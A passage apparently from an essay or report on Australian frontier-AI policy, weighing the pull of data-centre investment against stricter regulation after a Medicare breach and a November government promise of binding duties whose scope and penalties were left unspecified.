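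His remark about investment points to a drawback of competing for data centres that Egan's argument leaves out. A country hoping to host a developer may regulate it lightly before any contract exists, and so give up rules it could have applied to every company in its market. The Medicare breach then pushed Australia towards stricter rules. But when the government promised binding duties in November, it did not say which models they would cover or how large the penalties would be, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). So ministers still had to decide how much investment they were prepared to risk.
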